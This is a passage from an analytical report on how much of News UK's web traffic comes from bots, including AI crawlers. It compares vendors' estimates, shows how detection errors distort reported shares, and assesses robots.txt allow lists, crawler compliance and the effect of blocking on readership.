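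Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* investigates how well this filtering works. Adalytics, which analyses advertising data for large brands, obtained three sets of web-crawling records produced entirely by bots. The records covered more than two million websites and more than seven years. The bots were collecting pages for purposes such as research and security, and some identified themselves as bots. Companies nevertheless served them adverts for thousands of brands. The Wall Street Journal, a sister title of News UK's papers, was among the publishers whose pages carried these adverts.

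Adalytics also looked at labels from Integral Ad Science, which checks for publishers and advertisers whether visits are human. Its tool labelled 17% of page views by declared bots as valid human traffic, although the bots' names had been on the industry list since 2013. For undeclared bots, which don't use their real names, the figure was 77%. These percentages come from one company's tool and a sample of crawls, so they don't describe the whole industry. The data included no people, so Adalytics couldn't measure how often the tool mistakes a person for a bot.

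### Correcting a reported share

A publisher that knows how often its detector errs can correct the reported share. It needs the detection rate, which is the share of bots that the system catches, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of human traffic that the system wrongly counts as bots. The reported share is made up of bots caught and people misjudged:

reported share = (true share × detection rate) + ((1 − true share) × false-positive rate)

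Rearranging this gives the true share:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here are three invented cases in which the publisher reports that 20% of its traffic is non-human. The last three columns show what happens to every 100 units of traffic, rounded to whole numbers.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real bots | Bots missed | People counted as bots |
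|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| 60% | 1% | 32 | 13 | 1 |
| 95% | 5% | 17 | 1 | 4 |

In the first case, the reported 20% is nearly right. In the second, the system misses so many bots that the true share is almost a third. In the third, the system catches nearly every bot but mistakes one person in twenty for a bot, and the true share is only 17%. False positives matter this much because most of the traffic is human, so even a small error rate mislabels many people. The two errors can also cancel out. If the system catches 90% of bots and mistakes 2.5% of people for bots, a reported 20% is exactly right.

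The error rates of News UK and its supplier, Netacea, on News UK's sites are unknown, but the formula still puts some limits on the true share of bots. If News UK mistakes no more than 1% of human traffic for bots, a reported 20% means that bots make up at least 19% of the total, however well it detects them. For the true share to be below 15%, the system would have to mistake about 6% of human traffic for bots. A publisher would have good reason to fix an error of that size if it blocked readers, but might not notice one that affected only the count. A true share above a fifth seems more likely than one well below it, though this is an inference from how other detectors perform.

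How far the true share of bot traffic exceeds the reported share depends on which bots visit. If half of a site's bots declare themselves and the system catches all of those and 55% of the others (roughly DataDome's rate in the 2023 test), it catches 77.5% of bots overall. If it also counts 1% of human traffic as bots, a reported share of 20% would mean a true share of about 25%.

Changes in the detector can also look like changes in traffic. If bots make up a steady 25% and the false-positive rate stays at 1%, raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% lifts the reported share from 16% to 23%. News UK's non-human share is said to have fallen as the company tightened its defences, but better detection alone would have raised the reported share. The fall suggests that fewer bots came, as Jackson believes, or that more of them now pass as readers.

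### The same errors in different units

The formula works for sessions, page views or requests, but the publisher has to use error rates measured in the same unit as the share. On a site with 80 human sessions of 3 pages each and 20 bot sessions of 30 pages each, bots account for 20% of sessions and 71% of page views (600 out of 840).

If the detector misses two of the bot sessions, the reported bot share of sessions falls by 2 points, to 18%, but the bot share of page views falls by 7 points, to 64%. If it mistakes two human sessions for bots, the share of sessions rises by 2 points and the share of page views by less than 1. When bots open many pages, a count of page views is therefore distorted more than a count of sessions by missed bots, and less by people mistaken for bots.

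Counting sessions can also mislead, because the system has to recognise which requests came from the same visitor. If a bot doesn't keep cookies, the system may count each page it opens as a new session. The 20 bot sessions in this example could then become 600, raising the bots' share of sessions from 20% to 88% even though their behaviour hadn't changed.

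## Is a fifth high or low beside other measurements?

A fifth is low compared with most published estimates. Recent estimates of the bot share of traffic across the whole web range from about 30% to 57%. Figures from two security suppliers point to around 40% for news and publishing sites. All these estimates come from companies that sell ways to protect against bots or charge them, and the companies count different things.

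### Estimates for the web as a whole

Thales, a French technology company that sells bot protection under the Imperva name, estimates the bot share of web traffic each year. Its *Bad Bot Report* (2026) put the share at 53% for 2025, with bad bots making up 40% of all traffic and good ones, such as search and AI crawlers, 13%. The total for the year before was 51%, according to Thales' *Artificial Intelligence Fuels Rise of Hard-to-Detect Bots* (2025). The *Bad Bot Report* doesn't specify the unit behind its percentages, but it counts blocked bots in requests, so the shares probably refer to requests too. The data come from websites and apps that Thales protects. Businesses with a serious bot problem have the most reason to buy protection, so the bot share on these sites is probably higher than on a typical site.

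Fastly delivers websites for their owners and also sells bot management. Its *AI, Bots, and the Agentic Future of the Web* (2026) attributes 49% of requests in January 2026 to bots and calls 99% of those requests "unwanted". Fastly applies this label to any bot it can't verify, including ordinary programs that exchange data with a site, as well as to scanners and bots with false names. The label doesn't mean that site owners turned the bots away, so The Media Leader's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026) overstated the finding by describing 99% of bot traffic as unwanted by publishers.

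Fastly's estimate has also changed a lot. For the third quarter of 2025, Fastly put bots at only 29% of traffic, about 25% unwanted and 4% wanted. By January the unwanted share had almost doubled and the wanted share had fallen to 1%. A surge of unwanted bots alone would have lowered the wanted share only to about 3%, so Fastly may have changed its classification or the mix of sites it counts.

More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. The bot share Cloudflare reports depends on which requests it counts. Bots made up 35.5% of all requests, including those for images and scripts, in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier. These figures appear in TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which took them from Cloudflare Radar, the company's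 public data service. Bots made up 57.5% of requests for pages alone in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online, Cloudflare boss laments*. Affiverse's *Cloudflare Bot Data Raises New Questions for Affiliate Attribution* (2026) quotes Cloudflare's description of the chart behind the 57.5% figure, which confirms that it counts only page content.

Bots make up a smaller share of all traffic than of page requests because people's browsers request more files per page than many bots do, as in the earlier invented hour of traffic. The same gap appeared in the first quarter of 2026, when bots made up 30.5% of all traffic and more than half of page requests (Weiss, 2026, *Cloudflare Radar Special Report*).

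The June figure led to reports that bots had overtaken people for the first time, but Cloudflare's own data for 2025 make it doubtful that this was the first time. People generated an average of 43.5% of page requests that year, according to PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*, only one point more than in June 2026. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the date of the crossover was unclear because the data were "a bit messy". MediaPost's *Chatbot Traffic Rises 60% YoY* (2026) also changed the figure's meaning by attributing about 57% of web requests to "agentic AI bots", although Cloudflare's chart covers bots of every kind.

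From March to August 2026, roughly the six months Jackson described, bots made up about 33% of all requests on average in Cloudflare's monthly figures. If News UK counts all requests, its bot share is about three-fifths of that average. If it counts pages, the gap is much wider. The Cloudflare average also combines places with very different bot shares. In June, bots made up 11.8% of requests in Mexico and 76.6% in Singapore, a data-centre hub.

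Cloudflare's series can also shift without any change in traffic. On 24 September the bot share rose by about two percentage points overnight, and it averaged 39.6% for the rest of the month, compared with 35.2% before. The rise began on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker concluded that Cloudflare had probably changed what it classifies as automated. The jump came after Jackson's remarks, so it doesn't affect the 33%.

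### News and publishing sites

Other news sites are a better comparison than the whole web. In Thales' breakdown by industry, bots made up 37% of traffic to news sites in 2025, with 31% of traffic coming from bots classed as bad and 6% from bots classed as good.

Fastly doesn't give a bot share for publishers, but it says they received 14% more human traffic than its overall average of 51%. If "14% more" means a proportion of that average, publishers' traffic was about 58% human and 42% bots. Fastly's other figures for publishers add up to about 100% only on that reading.

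The two suppliers' figures for publishing are fairly close, but this may be luck. For travel sites, Thales' figures give a bot share of 55%, while the same calculation with Fastly's figures gives about 26%. Differences in which customers a supplier has, or in how it classifies bots, can evidently double the result within one industry.

News UK's traffic differs from Thales' news average in its make-up as well as its total:

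| Share of all traffic | News UK | Thales' news sites |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious or "bad" bots | 6% | 31% |
| Other bots | About 14% | 6% |
| All bots | About 20% | 37% |

Compared with Thales's figures, News UK appears to have more than twice the share of harmless bots and only a fifth of the share of bad ones. Part of this difference could be labelling, because Thales may class as bad some bots that News UK tolerates. But relabelling bots doesn't change their total, so it can't explain why News UK's overall bot share is lower.

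Another newspaper group's count of its own traffic would be a closer comparison than a supplier's average. A single site can be well below the all-web estimates, as the Chancery Lane Project was at 15% (described earlier), but a small legal charity's traffic is a poor guide to The Sun's.

### How much of the traffic comes from AI bots?

Jackson gave no separate figure for AI bots, but estimates for other sites run from less than 0.1% to 13%.

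TollBit's figure is the most relevant because its data come from publishers. In the last quarter of 2025 it recorded one AI bot visit for every 31 human visits, according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*. That is about 3% of human and AI bot visits combined, and slightly less of all traffic, which includes other bots. At the start of 2025 the ratio was one to 200. Training crawls fell by about 15% between the second and fourth quarters, while visits by bots that fetch pages for AI answers rose by about a third. TollBit had around 400 partner sites in mid-2025 and measured their traffic in page requests, as Buttle reported. Publishers worried about AI bots may be more likely to sign up, which could make the sample unrepresentative.

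Cloudflare's figure is similar. AI bots made 4.2% of page requests in 2025. Googlebot made another 4.5%, which Cloudflare counted separately because Googlebot serves both search and AI.

Fastly's figure is far lower. AI bots made up 8% of its wanted bots, and wanted bots made up 1% of requests, so verified AI bots accounted for less than 0.1% of all requests. For publishers, the same calculation gives 0.2% to 0.3%. Fastly counts every file a person's browser requests, which lowers the bots' share, and it puts any AI scraper it can't verify in the unwanted group, which these figures leave out.

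Akamai's figures mostly describe how AI bot traffic is distributed across industries. *AI Bots Threaten Foundation of Web-Based Business Models* (2025) reports that AI bots make up nearly 1% of all bot traffic on Akamai's platform. *Publishing Industry Under Attack* (2026) reports that media companies received 13% of AI bot traffic and that publishers received 40% of that, or about 5% of all AI bot traffic. None of these figures measures the share of a publisher's own traffic that comes from bots.

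A later release, Akamai's *Commerce Becomes the Epicenter for AI Bot Attacks and Agentic Fraud* (2026), seems to be mistaken in putting AI bots at 47.9% of all commerce traffic in December 2025. If AI bots are about 1% of bot traffic, they can't be more than about 1% of all traffic. For them to make up nearly half of commerce traffic, commerce would have to be no more than about 2% of what Akamai carries, which is hard to believe. More likely, commerce sites received 47.9% of AI bot traffic, which would also fit with media ranking second at 13%.

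The highest estimate comes from 51Degrees, which put AI bots at 13% of sessions in May 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. Its data cover customers in telecoms, advertising, media, retail, financial services and technology.

| Measurer | What it sells | Sites and period | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All bots** | | | | |
| News UK | Newspapers | Its own, six months of 2026 | Not given | About 20% |
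| Thales | Bot protection | Customers, 2025 | Probably requests | 53% |
| Thales, news only | Bot protection | News customers, 2025 | Probably requests | 37% |
| Fastly | Site delivery, bot management | Customers, January 2026 | Requests | 49% |
| Fastly, publishing only | Site delivery, bot management | Publishers, January 2026 | Requests | About 42% (calculated) |
| Cloudflare | Site delivery, bot controls | Its network, July to September 2026 | All requests | 35.5% |
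| Cloudflare | Site delivery, bot controls | Its network, June 2026 | Page requests | 57.5% |
| **AI bots only** | | | | |
| 51Degrees | Visitor identification, bot protection | Customers in six sectors, May 2026 | Sessions | 13% |
| TollBit | Charging AI bots for access | Partner publishers, October to December 2025 | Page requests | About 3% |
| Cloudflare | Site delivery, bot controls | Its network, 2025 | Page requests | 4.2%, without Googlebot |
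| Fastly | Site delivery, bot management | Customers, January 2026 | Requests | Under 0.1%, verified bots only |
| Akamai | Site delivery, bot protection | Its platform, 2025 | Bot traffic | Nearly 1% of bot traffic |

### Do the 51Degrees figures hold up?

The 51Degrees report received wide coverage for a 62.5% increase in AI bot traffic. That figure is the rise in AI bots' share of traffic, from 8% to 13%. MediaPost describes it correctly, but Brooker and The Media Leader present it as growth in traffic. The number of AI visits could have grown by more or less than 62.5%. If all other traffic stayed the same, AI visits would have had to grow by 72% to reach a 13% share. If total traffic fell by 10%, growth of 46% would have been enough.

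51Degrees' list of 72 AI bots is also questionable. It includes AhrefsBot, which mainly serves a marketing tool, and Microsoft's search crawler, BingBot. The company left out Googlebot because of its double role but kept BingBot. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* puts marketing crawlers, search crawlers and AI data scrapers in separate classes. AhrefsBot and BingBot accounted for 2.3% and 1.35% of sessions. Without them, the AI share would be a little over 9%.

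Much of the rest is AmazonBot, at 4.1% of sessions. It does not appear among the ten AI crawlers in a seven-day sample from Thales, or among the three that Fastly names as the most active. It may be unusually active on the sites that 51Degrees monitors. A publisher that rarely saw AmazonBot might have a comparable AI share of about 5%.

The daily counts don't fit the annual total. 51Degrees said it had analysed about three billion visits over a year, an average of 8.2 million a day. According to Brooker, AmazonBot alone made 6.43 million sessions on 29 May 2026. Meta's main crawler made 4.23 million, AhrefsBot 2.17 million and BingBot 1.62 million. Together, those four bots made 14.45 million sessions, well above the daily average for people and bots combined. They made up 85% of the AI bot sessions, so all 72 bots made about 17 million. If that was 13% of traffic, the sites had around 130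 million sessions that day, 16 times the average.

The counts also disagree with the percentages. AmazonBot's count and its 4.1% share imply a total of 157 million sessions, while AhrefsBot's count and its 2.3% share imply 94 million. The shares and counts must therefore cover different periods or different sites. The three billion visits might cover about a month, or the "daily" counts might cover longer than a day, but none of the three trade reports explains the discrepancy. The 13% could still be right even if the published totals are wrong, but it deserves less confidence than a figure whose published counts and shares agree.

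### Why do 51Degrees and TollBit differ fourfold?

Timing explains little of the difference between 51Degrees' 13% and TollBit's 3%. TollBit put AI bots at 2% of visits in the second quarter of 2025. 51Degrees put them at 8% in May of that year, also four times as high.

Some of the difference comes from which bots each company counts. TollBit has left search-indexing bots out of its AI count, and removing AhrefsBot and BingBot from the 51Degrees list lowers the ratio to about three to one.

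Counting sessions instead of page requests could explain most of the remaining gap. Suppose a site gets 97 page requests from people and 3 from AI bots. If people open four pages per session, there are about 24 human sessions. If each bot request counts as a new session, AI bots account for 3 of 27 sessions, or 11%, compared with 3% of page requests. But the effect can go the other way. Known Agents told Brooker that AmazonBot fetches far more pages per visit than a search crawler does. If 51Degrees groups those pages into one session, its AI share would be even higher in page requests, which would widen the gap with TollBit.

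The remaining difference may come from the kinds of sites measured. TollBit covers only publishers, while 51Degrees also covers shops, banks and telecoms companies. Neither gives enough detail to compare the same kind of site. Both also miss AI bots that pass as people.

### Why might News UK's share be low?

The most useful benchmark for the fifth that News UK reported is Thales' figure of 37% for news sites. That figure covers 2025, and Cloudflare's data suggest that bot shares have risen since, so the real gap may be larger. Several factors could explain the gap, and simple arithmetic shows how large each would have to be to account for it alone.

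News UK's defences may have driven bots away. If a site had 63 units of human traffic and 37 of bot traffic, the bot traffic would have to fall by more than half, to about 16 units, to make up a fifth of the total. Jackson's remark that the sites had become less of a target supports this explanation, as does the small share of malicious bots. However, Thales' figures come from sites that also have bot protection, so News UK's protection would have to deter far more bots than theirs does.

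News UK's bot share may be low because its human audience is unusually large, and crawlers don't increase in proportion to readers. News UK would need about 2.3 times as many human visits per bot visit as Thales' average news site, which is plausible for the publisher of The Sun. Fastly also found that bots made up a smaller share of requests for popular content, which it serves from stored copies (47%), than of requests that reached sites' own servers (60%).

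The whole gap between News UK's fifth and Thales' 37% could come from counting different kinds of requests. In June, Cloudflare recorded 1.35 bot requests for every human request when it counted only page requests, but 0.53 when it counted all requests. If Thales counted only page requests and News UK counted all requests, the same adjustment would lower Thales' 37% to about 19%. This explanation is less likely, though, because Thales probably counts all requests.

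If News UK's total includes apps and no bots use them, apps would have to supply about 46% of all its traffic to bring the non-human share down from 37% to 20%. That might be true of The Times, where most subscribers use the app, but it seems high for the whole company.

Missed bots could explain News UK's lower figure only if its system missed a great many. If 37% of News UK's traffic were automated and the system wrongly flagged 1% of people, it would have to catch only about 52% of bots to report 20%. Commercial detectors did about that badly against deliberately disguised traffic in 2023, but many of the bots that visit a newspaper's site identify themselves. Thales also classed only 14% of bot attacks on news sites as advanced, compared with 44% across all industries. Thales misses bots too, so News UK's system would have to miss more than Thales does.

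The available evidence doesn't favour any one of these explanations, and several smaller effects could together produce the same figure. News UK could settle two of the explanations by stating which unit it used to measure traffic and whether the total includes apps.

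## How does News UK decide which bots to admit, and does blocking work?

News UK now admits only the bots it has approved and uses commercial software to stop others. Evidence from other publishers suggests that blocking works fairly well against bots that give their real names but poorly against scrapers that hide their identity. A large news site that blocks bots may also lose some readers.

### From a block list to an allow list

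News UK started with a list of AI bots to block and let everything else through, Tobitt reported. Publishers usually put such a list in robots.txt, which groups its rules under bots' names. To refuse GPTBot, for example, a publisher adds that name and a line that disallows the whole site. If the file has no general rule, bots it doesn't name may crawl any page.

The public relations software company BuzzStream checked the files of leading news sites for *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* It found that thesun.co.uk had rules against named AI bots, including training bots, some of the bots that fetch pages for AI answers, and Perplexity's search crawler.

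A block list is hard to keep up to date. Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*), and a list written a year ago would let in every bot that has appeared since. Spelling mistakes also let bots in. Anthony Katsur, who runs the advertising standards body IAB Tech Lab, said a check of publishers' files had found "a lot of typos" (Tobitt, 2026, *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*).

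A block list can also turn away bots that a publisher might want. Known Agents' *2025 Year In Review* describes many publishers refusing AI search bots that could have sent them readers. Other publishers blocked some training bots but admitted others that did the same job. Known Agents offers a tool that writes blocking rules automatically, so it has an interest in pointing out these mistakes.

News UK then moved to an allow list, which in robots.txt is a rule that refuses every bot, plus separate entries for the ones the publisher admits. By November 2026, The Times, The Sun and The Scottish Sun all refused bots by default, Deck reported. Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers did so, and many of those belonged to News Corp.

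The general rule covers a new AI bot from its first visit, even if nobody at the publisher has heard of it. The American magazine group People Inc. went from blocking about 2,100 bots to blocking more than 30,000 when it adopted this kind of rule, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*.

Other publishers' lists of permitted bots give some idea of how News UK might choose. The Wall Street Journal admits more than 60 bots, including search crawlers and three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with News Corp. Reuters looks for a "fair value exchange", which can mean that the operator has a licence or that the bot brings in readers, supports advertising or keeps the site working. News UK probably applies similar tests, since it also depends on search traffic, advertising and licences.

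The main risk with an allow list is forgetting a bot that the publisher needs. People Inc. broke its email syndication for about five minutes because it overlooked the software that checks links before emails go out. News UK could make the same mistake with an uptime checker or a link-preview bot. It would probably catch those failures quickly, but a small research archive could stay blocked for years without anyone at the company noticing.

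Jackson said the allow list was still "not really nuanced and sophisticated enough". He may have meant that it admits or blocks each bot regardless of what the bot collects and why. A publisher can't, for example, admit Meta-ExternalAgent for indexing alone, because Meta also uses it for training. Cloudflare has tried to set rules by purpose. Digiday reported that in July 2026 Cloudflare announced new default settings, effective 15 September, that would allow crawling for search but block it for training and AI agents on pages with ads.

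An allow list also doesn't stop a scraper that identifies itself as Chrome, because a publisher has to admit browsers to let readers in.

### Bot-protection software

News UK uses Netacea's software to find bots that ignore its rules or hide what they are, according to Abu-Fadel. The allow list sets the policy for bots that identify themselves, while the software classifies visitors by their traits and behaviour.

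To illustrate what each step adds, suppose a publisher's site receives 20 units of bot traffic: 8 from bots the publisher wants, 3 from well-known AI crawlers, 3 from AI bots the publisher has never heard of, and 6 from scrapers posing as browsers. Suppose also that all the bots that identify themselves accurately follow the site's rules, and that the software catches two-thirds of the disguised traffic.

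| Policy | Unwanted units stopped | Unwanted units let in |
|---|---|---|
| Block list of well-known AI crawlers | 3 | 9 |
| Allow list | 6 | 6 |
| Allow list and software | 10 | 2 |

The software will sometimes turn away a real reader. The two lists rarely do, because they affect only visitors that give a bot's name.

Technical blocking can weaken a publisher's robots.txt rules. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) found that 715 of 10,000 of the web's most popular sites refused a request for the robots.txt file itself. Under the internet standard for robots.txt, a bot that gets this response may treat the site as having no restrictions. The site would then have to use technical blocks even against bots that would have obeyed its robots.txt rules.

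In January 2025 Netacea (2025) published a marketing case study of an unnamed client, one of the world's largest media groups, with several of the UK's biggest news websites. That description could fit more than one company. Netacea analysed the client's web logs and classed 24% of all traffic as malicious bots, some of which kept changing their network addresses or gave false user agents. After Netacea started blocking bots, the client's use of Amazon's cloud servers fell by 24%.

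The case study also advertises "potential savings" of £15 million a year but doesn't explain how Netacea calculated that figure. Lower cloud bills are unlikely to account for all of it. If £15 million were 24% of the client's cloud costs, those costs would have been £62.5 million a year, and Netacea's brochure version attributes the 24% reduction to a single flagship site. Netacea may have included subscriptions or licence fees that it thinks the client loses to scraping, but that is a guess.

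The matching 24% figures are also a little suspicious. Cloud use would fall by exactly the malicious bots' share of traffic if Netacea blocked all of them and each of their requests used as much capacity as the average human one. That could happen, but Netacea may have calculated one figure from the other. Its statement that attackers found its defences "impossible" to bypass deserves little weight, given that two rival products missed about half of disguised bots in the 2023 tests described earlier.

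### How common is blocking?

News publishers began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers in August 2023, when OpenAI published instructions for blocking its own. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism examined the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries and found that, by the end of that year, 48% blocked OpenAI's crawlers and 24% refused to let Google use their pages for AI. The share blocking OpenAI was 79% in the United States but 20% in Mexico and Poland. Newspapers and magazines blocked more often than news sites that had started online.

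In a more recent study, BuzzStream checked the robots.txt files of the 50 most visited news sites in the UK and the 50 most visited in the US for rules on 11 AI bots. Of the just under 100 sites left after it removed duplicates, 79% refused at least one training bot and 71% refused at least one bot that retrieves pages for AI answers.

Sites treated individual bots very differently, so the "at least one" figure doesn't show how often any particular bot was refused. 75% of sites refused CCBot and 62% refused GPTBot, but only 40% refused ChatGPT-User and 17% refused Perplexity-User. British sites were half as likely as American ones to refuse Google-Extended (29% against 58%).

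BuzzStream's figure of 14% for sites that refuse all 11 bots is doubtful. That would be at most 14 sites, but Tobitt listed 17 among the 50 biggest alone.

Large news sites block far more than other sites do, and smaller publishers probably fall somewhere in between. In November 2026, 16.8% of the popular websites whose files AnswerIndex could read blocked GPTBot. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, reports in *AI preferences and opt-out signals* that 41.3% of the sites it checks refuse CCBot.

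Known Agents' *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* shows that publishers' rules cover, on average, only 21% of known AI scrapers. This is consistent with BuzzStream's 79%, which is the share of publishers that block at least one scraper. For example, if there were 100 known AI scrapers and 80% of publishers blocked only the 20 most famous, each of those publishers would block just 20% of scrapers.

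Tiny and huge scrapers also count equally toward the 21%. In a separate index of more than 5,000 websites of all kinds, Known Agents attributes about 64% of AI training traffic to six bots: ClaudeBot, Meta-ExternalAgent, Amazonbot, Bytespider, GPTBot and CCBot. If a publisher's traffic were similar, refusing only those six would cover most of the training visits from bots that identify themselves, even though the six are a small fraction of the known scrapers.

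### Do bots obey robots.txt?

Known Agents reports that most AI scrapers comply with blocking instructions. Their compliance was 97.8% on its leaderboard in August 2026 and 90.9% in its index by November. Individual bots differed widely. Meta-ExternalAgent scored 99.7%, while the crawlers of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Moonshot scored 78% and 77%.

Known Agents estimates these scores from how much a bot's traffic falls after a site refuses it. The scores can be much too generous if an operator responds to a refusal by sending the same scraper back under the name Chrome, because traffic under the old name drops to zero and the bot appears to have obeyed perfectly. They can also be too harsh. A bot that relies on a stored copy of robots.txt, as Amazon's may, would seem to ignore a new rule until it read the file again.

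TollBit's figures are much worse. In the last quarter of 2025, 30% of AI bot scrapes broke explicit robots.txt rules, Digiday reported. For the first half of 2026, *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs robots.txt* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites had reached disallowed pages. Some fetchers did this on about half the sites that named them. The first figure is a share of scrapes and the second is a share of fetchers on European sites, so the drop from 30% to 15% doesn't show that behaviour improved.

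The two companies' results can both be right, because TollBit's count leaves out requests that bots stop making to obey a rule. Suppose AI bots make 1,000 requests a day for a set of pages, and the publisher then disallows those pages. If 910 of the requests stop and 90 continue, compliance is 91% by Known Agents' method. If the bots also make 210 requests a day for pages that are still open to them, the 90 forbidden requests are 30% of the 300 that remain, which is how TollBit calculates its first figure.

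The companies also count different bots. Known Agents' 90.9% covers scrapers that collect training data or supply data to AI companies. TollBit's figures include fetchers, which load pages live, and OpenAI and Google don't promise that their fetchers will follow robots.txt. IAB Australia, an advertising trade body, concluded that robots.txt is not a reliable control for fetchers, PPC Land reported. Known Agents and TollBit also have a commercial interest in the results, since Known Agents' tools help publishers write robots.txt rules and TollBit benefits if publishers think those rules aren't enough.

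Independent research supports some of the scepticism. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) at Duke University used the university's web logs to study how 130 self-identified bots responded to robots.txt. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. But a university's websites may attract different bots from a newspaper's, and some AI companies have changed their crawlers since.

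Publishers disagree about how useful robots.txt is. Clarkson-Bennett of The Telegraph told BuzzStream that blocking through the file was "almost wholly ineffective" and that publishers needed to block bots on the network that delivers their pages. Reuters uses robots.txt for its allow list even though it knows many bots ignore the file. Its executives say the public list supports licensing talks and makes unauthorised scraping easier to identify.

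Blocking can be worthwhile even if it only makes scraping slower or more expensive. Lindsay Van Kirk of People Inc. said a block-all policy adds about two seconds to most scrapers' requests. Some scrapers get around it by paying to send their traffic through home internet connections, which reduces their profits. News UK's defences could therefore be useful even if a determined scraper still gets every article.

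### What does blocking do to a publisher's own traffic?

A newspaper could lose readers if chatbots mention it less often after it blocks their bots. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tested for such a loss at 30 large news sites, including the-sun.com, The Sun's American site. They used archived copies of robots.txt to find the week when each site first refused an AI bot, which 24 of the 30 eventually did.

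They then compared the change in visits at sites that had blocked with the change over the same weeks at sites that hadn't blocked yet or never did. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influences all the sites equally, such as a quiet summer for news. It assumes that visits to both groups would have changed in the same way if nobody had blocked.

Visits were about 7% lower in the six weeks after blocking. Zhao and Berman repeated the analysis with three sources of traffic data. The table shows their results as percentages, converted from logarithms.

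| Data | What it covers | Estimated change | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | Estimated worldwide visits | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush | Estimated visits | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore | Desktop browsing by American households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore result matters most because it comes from a panel of people, so a fall can't just be blocked bots disappearing from the count. It is also the least certain result, and its interval includes zero. Another statistical method put the fall in the same data at only about 2%, also with an interval that included zero.

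The-sun.com had about 1.01 billion visits in 2023, so a 7% fall, the average in the study, would mean roughly 1.4 million fewer visits a week. The study doesn't estimate the effect on any single site, though.

Zhao and Berman checked for other explanations. Traffic at the sites that blocked had not been falling relative to the others beforehand. When the researchers assigned false blocking dates at random, they found no consistent decline after those dates. Of the 24 sites that blocked, 19 made no other changes to robots.txt around that time, and the other five made only minor ones. But a publisher could have altered its paywall or cut its marketing in the same month without touching robots.txt.

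The loss was clearest among the 50 largest publishers. For those ranked 101 to 500, the estimate was slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a longer follow-up, the effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks.

Zhao and Berman think the most likely cause is that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less, so fewer people later went directly to their sites. It is hard to see how this could happen within six weeks, because blocking a training crawler doesn't remove articles from existing models, and AI services sent few readers to news sites at the time. The study gives large publishers a reason to watch their traffic after blocking, but it doesn't establish that blocking will lose them readers.

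It also offers little evidence about News UK's current policy. The main analysis stops before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, and most of the sites had refused only a few named AI bots. People now get far more of their information from AI answers, so disappearing from those answers could do a publisher more harm. An allow list that admits AI search bots might avoid much of that harm.

Reuters, a more recent example, introduced its allow list in May 2026 and reported in June that its traffic had not fallen. This is one publisher's own account after about a month. Losing clicks from chatbots is unlikely to reduce traffic much by itself, because AI chat services supply only about 0.1% of human page views in Known Agents' index. A larger loss would have to come from losing readers who see a newspaper mentioned in an AI answer and visit it later, or from losing search traffic if the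 publisher also blocked search engines' crawlers.

### Publishers reconsidering their blocks

In October 2025 four publishing executives whose companies had taken a hard line on AI bots said they were rethinking it, according to Digiday's *Why some publishers are flipping their position on whether to block AI*. One executive's company had seen more visits from AI services, and its search team had asked colleagues not to block the bots responsible. It sent training bots to TollBit but let AI search bots in. Another executive thought it "self-defeating" to block everything when the company wanted AI systems to know about some of its articles.

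These four executives gave no traffic figures, and at least one said the company had made no decision. Reuters, Time and Dow Jones have since moved to refusing bots by default. This may still fit what the four executives wanted, because an allow list can admit a search bot while keeping a training bot out. Time's list has about 70 bots, including some from the big AI companies.

Steven said on the panel with Jackson that the Daily Mail was moving "from monitoring to enforcing" against AI scrapers, Abu-Fadel reported. The Mail's robots.txt already disallowed all 11 bots in BuzzStream's study, so enforcing presumably means technical blocks on bots that ignore the file. At the same time, the Mail is testing ways to help its commercial partners appear in ChatGPT and other AI systems.

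## What do bots cost a publisher, and will AI companies pay?

Bots can cost a publisher money in three ways. The publisher pays to serve their requests, bot visits distort its audience and advertising figures, and AI companies can use the articles that bots collect to answer people who would otherwise have visited the site. For a company of News UK's size, lost readers are probably the largest cost, but the hardest to measure. Some AI companies pay large publishers for licences, but payment for individual bot visits is still mostly experimental.

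### Serving the pages

Trusted Reviews, a British site that reviews consumer technology, shows how bad the first cost can get. Its chief executive, Chris Dicker, told Tobitt that AI bots scraped it 1.6 million times on 16 August 2025 and took it offline several times (*AI bots bombard publisher websites with 'no meaningful value exchange'*). Bots usually scraped it 70,000 to 100,000 times a day. Spread evenly over the day, 1.6 million scrapes is about 19 requests a second, which a national newspaper's site should handle easily. Since the site went down, the requests probably came in bursts, or the site had little spare capacity.

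Dicker also sits on the board of the Independent Publishers Alliance, some of whose members told him that scraping had forced them onto bigger hosting packages, at a cost of thousands of pounds a year. That is significant for a small publisher but would be negligible for News UK. Stuart Forrest, who runs search optimisation at Bauer Media, doubted that scraping was a huge cost for many publishers yet, but he expected the companies that deliver their pages to raise prices when contracts came up for renewal. Netacea claimed that one client could save £15 million, a far larger sum, but didn't show how it calculated the figure.

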